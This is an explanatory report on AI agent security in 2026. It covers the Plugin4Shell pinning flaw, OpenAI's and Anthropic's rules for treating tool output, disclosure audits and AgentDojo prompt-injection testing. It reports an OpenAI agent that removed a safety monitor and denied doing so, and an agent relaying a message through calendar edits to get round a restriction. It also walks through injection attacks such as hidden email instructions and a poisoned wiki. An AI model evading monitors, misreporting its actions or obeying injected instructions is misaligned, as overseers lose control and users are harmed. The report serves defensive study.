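PromptArmor has a commercial reason to make these changes sound alarming, and many of them are probably improvements that users wanted. It says changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic reviewed the changes before they took effect, and an outsider can't tell from the listings. The two companies could show whether they did by publishing a dated log of each connector's changes and reviews.

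### Plugin4Shell

To stop a plugin from changing after review, a coding agent's marketplace can *pin* it to a particular commit, a saved version of its code with a 40-character identifier. Each time the agent installs the plugin, it should get exactly the code that the reviewer read. GitHub's reference for Copilot describes pinned installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", meaning that later changes by the plugin's owner don't affect them.

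On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could label other code so that Git, the program that fetches the code, would choose it over the pinned version. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

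To use the flaw, an attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns dishonest, someone steals the author's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR's earlier research suggests that this is realistic. It reported that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

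AIR reported the flaw to all four companies in June. They responded very differently.

| Product | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages. OpenAI's changelog for the fixed version includes the entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" ("SHA" refers to the 40-character identifier). Anthropic's release notes list nine changes but don't mention the fix, so the evidence for it is AIR's statement that Anthropic confirmed it. Anthropic may have had a good reason not to announce the fix in June, since an announcement could have shown attackers how to exploit the other three products.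 That reason was much weaker once AIR had published the details. On September 18, none of the four companies had issued a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number (the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws), according to a Hacker News report that Digital Matters cites.

AIR wrote in its headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents", but fewer users were probably exposed. AIR notes that GitHub rejects the kind of label that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requires. Even without a fix, Copilot users should therefore be safe from this attack if all their plugins come from GitHub repositories, but Copilot also accepts pinned plugins from other Git hosts. GitHub makes the same promise for those in its reference, and Digital Matters found it still there after AIR had shown how to break it.

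## The safety principles that developers have published

Developers' safety principles describe how a model or a whole range of products should behave. They are broader than GitHub's promise about pinned plugins, which was specific enough for a security company to prove false, and most are harder to check. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, a long rulebook with worked examples. Anthropic has published a short list of aims for its agents, as well as a constitution that it uses in training Claude.

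### Who can give the model orders

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and revises it often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, 2026, partly about how the model should treat teenagers, and a much larger one followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October version as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section on faithfulness now contains the rules on whose instructions count.

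Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation, including OpenAI.
2. System: other rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation.
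3. Developer: instructions from the business or programmer who builds an app on OpenAI's models.
4. User: requests from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests that the user wants something else.
6. No authority: tool output, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages.

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both are at the same level. A business that builds a mail assistant can therefore forbid it to write to outside addresses, and a user can't lift the ban by asking. The exception is a conflict between two root rules, in which case the model should do nothing. The Spec's own rules have levels too, so many of them are defaults that a business or a user can change.

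### When the model may act on tool output

In the earlier mail example, the courier's email has no authority, so the model should treat the hidden instruction to forward ten messages as a fact about the email and carry on with the summary.

This becomes harder when the user delegates authority to something the model will read. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, even though the model receives the file as tool output. The model therefore has to judge each instruction it finds. Under the 2025 version, it should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently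 in its answer.

Suppose the user had asked the mail assistant to deal with the day's messages instead of only summarising them. The assistant could then reasonably change the calendar based on the colleague's note about the meeting. The hidden instruction in the courier's message would still be irrelevant. If the supplier's invoice asked for payment into a new bank account, the request could be genuine, but a mistake would be expensive, so the assistant should ask the user before paying.

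The model should also consider where the text came from. OpenAI considers an instruction file in the current project more trustworthy than an unknown file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not trustworthy at all. Even a page the user has chosen can be unsafe. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The user delegated authority to the page, but the model should stop and ask because those steps contradict normal security practice.

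All this depends on the model's judgement. The role attached to a message shows that the text came from a tool, but not whether the user would want the model to act on it. The fake restructuring email described earlier worked because it looked like something a colleague might send. In a submission to NIST, the American standards agency, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an agent has "no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions". If that is right, a model trying to follow OpenAI's rule could still break it by mistaking injected instructions for legitimate tool output.

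### Scope and side effects

OpenAI also limits what the model may do when the instructions are genuine. The 2025 version requires a *scope of autonomy*, a shared understanding with the user of which steps the model may take, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. The product's design can set this scope, as when a user of a coding tool chooses to have changes applied automatically, or the model can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The model lists what it plans to reserve, suggests a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and waits for the user to agree before booking anything.

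OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or create sub-agents (other agents that do part of its work) unless its instructions explicitly authorise this. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope and obey a request to stop.

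OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers at least partly supports this.

Within the scope, the model should minimize *side effects*, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's examples include purchases, sent emails, deleted files and web requests that contain private data. If a user asks the model to clean up a mailbox, it should offer to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Before a step it can't undo, it might make a backup or do a trial run.

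In another example, a user gives the model a Social Security number and an income and asks about a tax credit. The model finds a web page with instructions to put both numbers into a web address for an instant answer. The model should look for a better source, because opening that address would send the numbers to whoever runs the site. Safe Url is software meant to catch this kind of leak if the model gets this wrong.

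Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so most of this probably still applies. But OpenAI has moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level, so a business or user can now override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites output from Anthropic's Opus model saying that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

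That seems plausible for users, who could always widen the scope to include deletions. The change matters more to someone testing another company's product. If a travel app's agent made a non-refundable booking when a refundable one would have done, the old version would have counted it as a breach whatever the business behind the app had told the model. Now the business may have told the model to disregard side effects, so a tester would need to read its instructions, which users don't usually see, to know whether the booking was a breach. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour, but it only encourages businesses that use its API to do the same.

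A related rule, which remains at root level, is that the model should treat side effects as real even if the task appears to be a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. OpenAI explained in 2025 that tests can measure safety properly only if the model behaves consistently in tests and in use.

The October 2026 version also adds a section on oversight, under which the model should support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report evidence that something has compromised oversight. Another addition is that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

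Anthropic's submission to NIST describes a good test case for that last rule, in which an agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. No attacker is involved, and the agent has permission to edit the calendar. This would presumably break OpenAI's new rule if someone had forbidden the agent to send messages, but it is much less clear that any restriction existed if nobody had thought to give it an email tool.

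### Anthropic's five principles

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which lists five principles the company says it aims to follow. They are to keep humans in control, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy across long interactions, and secure agents' interactions with other systems.

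Anthropic explains each principle mostly through examples. An agent that manages expenses might notice that a company is paying for too many software subscriptions, but a person would probably want to approve any cancellations. An agent asked to reduce customer losses might contact the facilities team about office layouts, which would confuse its user unless it explained that sales staff in a noisy part of the office were losing more customers. An agent that helps several departments might learn of a confidential decision in one and mention it in another.

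The examples show what the principles aim for, but not how far to apply them. On transparency, for instance, Anthropic acknowledges that too little detail leaves people unable to judge an agent's progress and too much overwhelms them. It says it tries to find a middle ground and will need to keep adjusting.

One passage is more definite, but it is now out of date. To illustrate human control, Anthropic says that Claude Code can read files freely by default but must ask for approval before any action that modifies code or systems. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, which doesn't ask before editing files in the project folder. Anthropic could reasonably argue that it still follows the principle, since users can stop Claude at any time and the principle stresses approval before high-stakes decisions. It also said from the start that it planned to revise the framework.

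In April 2026, Anthropic described in *Trustworthy agents in practice* how it had applied three of the principles. One example for human control is Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it begins. Anthropic says sub-agents make supervision harder because the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow, and that it is still exploring ways to address this.

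Anthropic says it trains Claude to align with what users want by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This suggests that the training has had some effect, but it doesn't establish that Claude pauses at the right moments.

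Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, contains the rule closest to OpenAI's on tool output. Under this rule, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply follow them, but can consider them when working out what the user wants. According to Anthropic, the constitution also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

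The two companies therefore want much the same behaviour in the mail example, but they try to get it in different ways. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue more, and thinks the October 2026 update widened this difference. A model with good character might cope better with a situation that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can usually check more easily whether a model followed a rule than whether it has good character.

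### The principles compared

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's published principles |
|---|---|---|
| What authority does tool output have? | None, unless someone with authority delegates it | Claude should treat it as information |
| When must the model ask? | Before leaving the agreed scope; before potentially costly actions if the instructions are doubtful | Before high-stakes decisions; when only the user can settle what they want |
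| How should it limit side effects? | Keep them to a minimum and prefer reversible steps; users and businesses can override this since October 2026 | Avoid going beyond what the user intended |
| What should it record? | The scope, in a form the platform can audit; significant actions and how to reverse them | The framework asks for visibility into the agent's work, such as a live to-do list |
| What can outsiders use to test it? | Detailed rules, dated versions and public test prompts | Public principles, with few exact requirements |

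Neither company's principles give outsiders a right to inspect records. OpenAI's proposed record of scope is for the platform, and Claude Code's to-do list is for the user. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic lists audit logs among the established practices for businesses that deploy agents. It adds that how much protection an agent needs depends on what it can reach, so a coding assistant in a sandbox needs less than an agent that can change a live system.

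The table does not show whether xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers have published comparable principles. Microsoft published a rulebook for its own AI in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Google and Meta each published principles in 2025 that focus instead on what an agent has the power to do. Google's three principles are that agents must have clearly defined human controllers, that their powers must be limited, and that people must be able to observe their actions and planning.

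Meta's "Rule of Two" is more exact, and resembles Willison's rule about data theft. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or there is some other reliable check. The mail assistant has all three, so under Meta's rule it couldn't send messages on its own. An outsider could work this out from the list of tools and the approval settings, without testing the model. The rule is less helpful for an agent with only two of the properties, which can still do harm, for example by giving a false summary of a hostile document.

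### Testing whether a model complies

In February 2025, OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that anyone could copy or adapt the Model Spec, and that it was releasing a set of test prompts with the text. In March 2026 it added Model Spec Evals, a larger set of test scenarios. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these scenarios are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with few examples.

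OpenAI also published a chart of how well its models had complied with each section over time. It believes the results reflect a real and broad improvement, but adds that older models are at a slight disadvantage because it tested them against newer rules.

A few examples for each rule are enough to find rules that a model often breaks, but not to establish that it breaks a rule only rarely. If a model obeyed hidden instructions once in every thousand attempts, a test with ten examples would miss the fault about 99% of the time. A fault that rare would still matter in a product that reads millions of emails.

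Outsiders can run their own larger tests. They could put the courier's message in a test mailbox, ask for a summary a thousand times, and count how often the model tries to forward anything. This would work best through the API with a mail tool that the tester controls, because the tester's program would then receive every tool call. In a finished product, an approval gate or a filter might stop the outgoing email after the model had already broken the rule. OpenAI points out that the Spec covers the model and not the entire product, so finding that no email was sent is evidence of the product's safety but not necessarily of the model's compliance.

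Cases that call for judgement are harder to score. Two testers could easily disagree about whether an instruction in a colleague's email was "clearly intended and low risk". More examples might help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach the reader or the model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Anthropic raises a similar problem in its submission to NIST. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and everything from one person. The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only that person's emails from last month. Anthropic argues that existing security standards have no category for this failure, because the agent worked as designed and stayed within its permissions. It wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for such failures, and says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving.

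The Model Spec does give grounds to criticise the agent here. Deleting many emails is hard to reverse and the request was ambiguous, so the model should have asked the user or archived the messages. A tester could check whether it did either without deciding what the user meant.

According to Constantin, OpenAI repeated in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so even a clear breach of it may not be a broken promise. OpenAI had given several reasons in March. Training can lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model that gives the right answers in training may also have learned them for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

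OpenAI also says that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its current models do, which gives outsiders a rough deadline for models to comply. A model that breaks a rule added only a few weeks earlier may just need more training, but that is a poor excuse for breaking the rule on tool output, which has been in the Spec since at least October 2025.

Anthropic's five principles contain fewer statements that anyone could test this way. One is that tools in its reviewed MCP directory "must adhere" to its standards for security, safety and compatibility. An outsider could look for listed connectors that don't meet them. It would be harder to find out whether Anthropic had reviewed a connector again after it changed, and PromptArmor's study of the directories left this unclear.

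### Do the principles bind anyone?

An objection to principles like these is that a company can keep them whatever it does. Claude Code went from asking before every change to leaving most decisions to software, and both designs fit the principle of keeping humans in control. A company that only "aims" to follow a principle can also fail repeatedly without contradicting itself. OpenAI's rules are more precise, but OpenAI writes them, decides when its models are ready to follow them, and can change them without anyone else's consent. Its staff approve the final text, although it says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

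Anthropic defends a degree of generality. It told NIST that overly prescriptive approaches could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Its own experience is a reasonable example. A rule written in 2025 might have required a person to approve every command, yet most of the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment failed to reject a dangerous one. This is a reason not to fix the method too early, but Anthropic could still commit to a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful actions that users didn't ask for, and let its engineers choose the method.

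OpenAI argues almost the opposite about model behaviour, saying that ambiguity causes more problems as models become more capable and act more independently. A single rule to be "helpful and safe" would give people outside the company nothing specific to debate and leave everything else to the model.

OpenAI's rules for tools have become more specific since the first version. The 2024 default behaviours, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Use the right tool for the job". By October 2025, the rules included a shutdown timer and a list of activities that need explicit permission.

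Users, journalists and regulators can hold a company to specific rules even where no law requires the company to follow them. OpenAI calls the Spec an accountability tool that helps people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or intended. This is most useful when people disagree about the right behaviour, such as whether an agent that finds evidence of fraud in its user's files should report it to the authorities. The 2025 version forbids the model from acting as a law enforcer and gives whistleblowing as an example. A journalist who discovered that an agent had sent such a report could call it a breach of OpenAI's rules without first settling whether the report was ethical.

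Publishing dated versions also makes it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed. OpenAI's short release note for October 29, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), says only that the update "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". Someone who read only this note wouldn't know that the principle had become easier to override. But the Spec's changelog recorded the move to user level, and Mowshowitz wrote about it five days later. Anthropic's current permissions guide for Claude in Chrome, by contrast, doesn't mention that the rule on permanent deletions has changed.

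This kind of accountability works only if outsiders find out what the models do. Constantin reports that, a week before the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI said one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. Both acts conflict with what OpenAI asks of its models, and critics could point to the text because OpenAI had chosen to disclose the incident.

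## Outside audits: how much developers disclose

Finding out how much AI companies generally disclose requires searching many companies' documents for answers to the same questions. Several research groups have done this for AI models and safety frameworks, and one has done it for agents.

### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, describes 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers used AI models with web search to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and work from loosely worded instructions. It also had to be open to the public, suited to general tasks and usable without programming skills, and either the agent or its developer had to be prominent. The final list has 12 chat assistants and similar products, 5 browser agents, and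 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents. The index includes Claude Code because people can use it for more than programming, but it excludes GitHub Copilot.

Each agent has 45 fields, for a total of 1,350. They include who develops the agent, which tools it can use, which actions need approval, how it identifies itself to websites and how its developer has tested it. The researchers ran no experiments and relied on public documents, demonstrations and, where they could open an account, the product's own interface. Each researcher filled in the same fields for all thirty agents, so that every company faced the same standard, and a second researcher checked the result. They had to settle disagreements about only 37 fields.

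On December 12, 2025, the researchers sent each company a draft and asked for corrections by January 11. About 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on only four of the thirty agents. The holidays may partly explain the low response.

### What was missing

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in the eight safety fields for each agent, which include guardrails, sandboxing, test results and known incidents. Across the thirty agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

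| What the researchers looked for | Agents with public information, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Whether the agent discloses by default that it is AI | 9 |
| Third-party testing | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |

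The figure for third-party testing is probably generous, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers count only three products with documented outside tests: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. For the other four, developers may have published something less useful. HubSpot, a sales and marketing software company, had an outside company try to break into Breeze, its platform for building agents, but published neither the method nor the results.

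Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). The missing information about browser agents is worrying because these agents read pages that anyone can write and often leave the user little chance to step in. For example, the researchers found that users can't easily intervene once Perplexity's Comet has started a task, and they found no safety tests of the agent, no outside testing and no sandbox. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but it hasn't published how well Comet itself resists it.

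Claude Code was the only product with all eight safety fields filled. Moonshot's agent and the general-purpose agent Manus each had one filled.

However, a filled field isn't always a good sign. One of the eight fields covers known incidents, and Claude Code's entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign. Its sandboxing entry describes a sandbox that is off until the user turns it on, and a product that sandboxed every command by default would have received the same credit.

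### Two system cards or four?

Staufer and colleagues give two different counts of agents with their own system cards. In their findings, they list four: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google's model for operating a computer. But in a case study of ChatGPT agent, they write that only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one.

The difference between the two counts is unexplained, but Claude Code's entry suggests a reason. For safety tests, the entry cites the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, because that card has a section on the misuse of agents. The higher count may include sections of this kind, while the lower one may include only separate documents. The AI Agent Index's website states more cautiously that 13 of the thirty agents work with the highest levels of autonomy, and that four of those disclose some safety evaluation of the agent.

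The lower count is more useful for learning about a whole product, because tests of a model don't cover a product's approval gates.

### What other audits ask about tools

The first edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 systems as of December 31, 2024, and also found little information about how developers manage risk. Comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved, because the researchers changed the rules for choosing agents and kept only nine fields unchanged.

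Other audits cover models or whole companies and include much less about tools. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about matters such as training data, the model's basic properties and its use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall probably comes from stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74% in 2024.

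Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores particular models, including o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic, rather than products such as ChatGPT or Claude Code. A company could therefore score well while publishing little about what its assistant may do with a user's mailbox.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, leaves the grading to seven outside experts. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No indicator is specifically about tools. The closest are probably bug bounties, the handling of major incidents, and whether a company publishes its system prompts, which can contain a product's instructions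 for using tools.

Two further reviews examine safety frameworks, the companies' policies on catastrophic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Their 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers address tools indirectly, noting that better scaffolds can make an unchanged model more dangerous and so require new safeguards.

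METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares policies from the same 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) but doesn't score them. The paper discusses tools mainly under "capability elicitation", which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Seven of the 12 policies cover elicitation. Microsoft's, for instance, calls for connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximise its performance. OpenAI's policy also applies to any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including agents used only inside the company.

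In these policies, tools matter mostly because they could make a model capable of helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, which is a different risk from prompt injection.

| Audit | What it assesses | Date | What it asks about tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Evidence to December 31, 2025 | Which tools, MCP support, approvals, sandboxing, conduct on the web |
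| Stanford CRFM | Main models of 13 companies | December 2025 | Not a topic in its main findings |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Evidence to June 3, 2026 | No indicator specifically about tools |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 2025 | No separate heading; scaffolds as a reason to update safeguards |
| METR | Frameworks of the same 12 companies | December 2025 | Whether tests give the model tools that improve its performance |

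These audits can rank the same companies differently. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's review, 21% to 20%, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. SaferAI judged only the text of each framework and marked down phrases such as "may consider", while the panel also drew on research, test results and companies' records. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

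### "None found" and "none"

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent. An agent marked "None found" for sandboxing may have no sandbox, or it may have a good one that its developer never publicly described.

The researchers sometimes blur this distinction themselves. They report that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI, but they base this on 21 of the 30 agents having no documented default, and some of those may well disclose it. A tester could check by having each agent write to a stranger, but the index excluded experiments.

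Auditors can also miss documents that exist, especially if they search in English for a Chinese company's policies. To reduce this risk, Staufer and colleagues consulted two experts on Chinese AI when choosing agents, and two native Chinese speakers checked for safety frameworks published only in Mandarin. They had no similar check for other languages. Even so, they found a framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China. They add that the other companies may follow safety standards without publicly documenting it.

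The exception was Z.ai, though other auditors disagree. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that Z.ai has no published safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list the company, under its older name Zhipu AI, among six that had promised a framework in 2024 but not published one. The auditors probably disagree because the AI Agent Index accepts any company-wide safety documentation, while SaferAI wanted a formal policy on catastrophic risks.

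Auditors who search in the right language may still judge a company by the wrong expectations. Auditors in the United States and Europe are used to companies that publish voluntary policies, while a Chinese company may put more effort into satisfying its regulator. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its panel a summary of Chinese AI rules. The summary can help the panel interpret the absence of a document, but it can't show what the company does in practice.

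Even a complete set of documents may be inaccurate. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may underrate a company that does careful work but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card (a short report on a model's properties and tests), although the company's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

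Counting documents also doesn't measure their quality. A company can earn credit for hiring an outside auditor even if the auditor lacks the necessary skill or independence.

### Whose gap is it?

It isn't always clear who should have disclosed the information an audit finds missing. In HubSpot's Breeze, the model comes from OpenAI, HubSpot supplies the scaffold, and a business sets up the agent and decides what it may do. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every setup its customers will choose, and the customers can't inspect the model.

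Staufer and colleagues gave no credit for tests of a model alone, even to HubSpot, which doesn't train the model. This seems reasonable, because the same model could be harmless with access to a product catalogue and dangerous with permission to email every customer. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that a customer can add, but don't describe a sandbox. OpenAI's and HubSpot's documents don't show which guardrails a particular business has turned on.

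The platforms also generally leave it to the business to tell people they are dealing with AI. If the business doesn't realise this is its responsibility, or would rather not tell them, the people who receive the agent's messages may never find out.

Responsibility is clearer for ChatGPT agent because OpenAI controlled the model and the scaffold and could observe how people used the product. But it had limited control over the outside websites and services that the agent used.

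Most of the thirty agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so outside testers can learn something about many products by studying a few models. But if a new version of one of those models is worse at resisting prompt injection, many products could become more vulnerable at once, including some whose developers have changed nothing.

A possible remedy is an *agent card*, which the business that runs an agent would fill in. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners want such cards to list the tools and MCP servers an agent uses, its level of autonomy, and evidence of "least privilege", which means that the agent can reach only what it needs for its task, not everything its user is allowed to open. The practitioners wanted the cards for internal use, since a large company may have thousands of agents and no clear record of who is responsible for them. If businesses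 published the cards, outsiders would have the information that OpenAI and HubSpot can't supply.

### The charge of selective disclosure

Staufer and colleagues suspect that companies disclose selectively, a weaker form of "safety-washing" in which they publish high-level frameworks but only some of the evidence needed to judge the risk. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts it more strongly, accusing developers of sharing plenty of data about what agents can do while "withholding evidence" of safety practices.

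The figures support part of this charge. Companies described their products' features thoroughly but their safety poorly. Fifteen of the thirty agents have a safety framework, but developers have published results from their own safety tests for only five. The contrast is weaker in test results alone, because most developers publish few of any kind. Only nine agents have published capability benchmarks.

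"Withholding" also implies that the companies have the evidence. Some may never have run the tests, which would be worse for their users but would not be selective disclosure. Readers can't tell from the index whether a company withheld results or never ran the tests.

Companies can also have innocent reasons for disclosing little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed public promise can expose a company to legal claims if the company fails to keep it. A full description of a filter can help attackers get around it. Companies that sell to businesses often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects data. Only five of the thirty agents had no such standard documented. These certificates show that a company has submitted to some outside checks, but not that anyone has tested whether its agent follows malicious instructions in emails.

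None of this fully excuses the gaps. The companies received drafts with the empty fields marked, and a company that already had a public document could have replied with a link. Companies can also publish how often an attack succeeded in a test without revealing how their classifiers work, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Weak incentives probably explain gaps in disclosure more than negligence does. The large AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of Stanford's ranking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a commercial company can disclose a great deal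 if it wants to.

A company with good safety test results has a reason to advertise them, so a buyer who finds none should be a little more doubtful that the product is safe. The buyer, unlike a stranger who receives the agent's emails, can also ask the company directly.

### What has changed since the cutoff

The AI Agent Index is now almost a year old. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and closed Atlas, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI. ChatGPT agent was one of four products, out of the thirty in the index, with published safety tests of the agent. It was also the only one that signed its requests to websites, so its withdrawal may have ended that practice among the indexed products.

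SaferAI's scores are also dated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had graded. The new version weakens the commitment on pausing development, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse that change.

Audits are also beginning to cover what happens after models are released. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 companies document the effects of their models. Among other things, it looked at whether companies share usage information and report incidents and policy breaches.

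Some developers have published much more about their agents in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have reported their tests of the classifiers that approve agents' actions. Both companies already disclosed more than most, so a new count might show a wider gap between them and other developers.

A new count would also have to update the most complete entry in the index. That entry describes Claude Code as needing the user's permission to edit files and run commands, but auto mode has since become the default.

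## Controlled experiments: how often attacks succeed and which defences hold

The AI Agent Index recorded whether developers had published safety tests but didn't interpret the results. Prompt injection results are hard to interpret because a defence that stops 99% of one set of attacks can fail against nearly all of another.

### A task, a hidden instruction and two kinds of score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use. It simulates four environments: an office suite with mail and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has *user tasks*, such as counting the day's appointments, and *injection tasks*, which an attacker might want done, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The tester hides an injection task in content that the agent will read while it works on a user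 task. The first version paired 97 user tasks with the injection tasks in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases.

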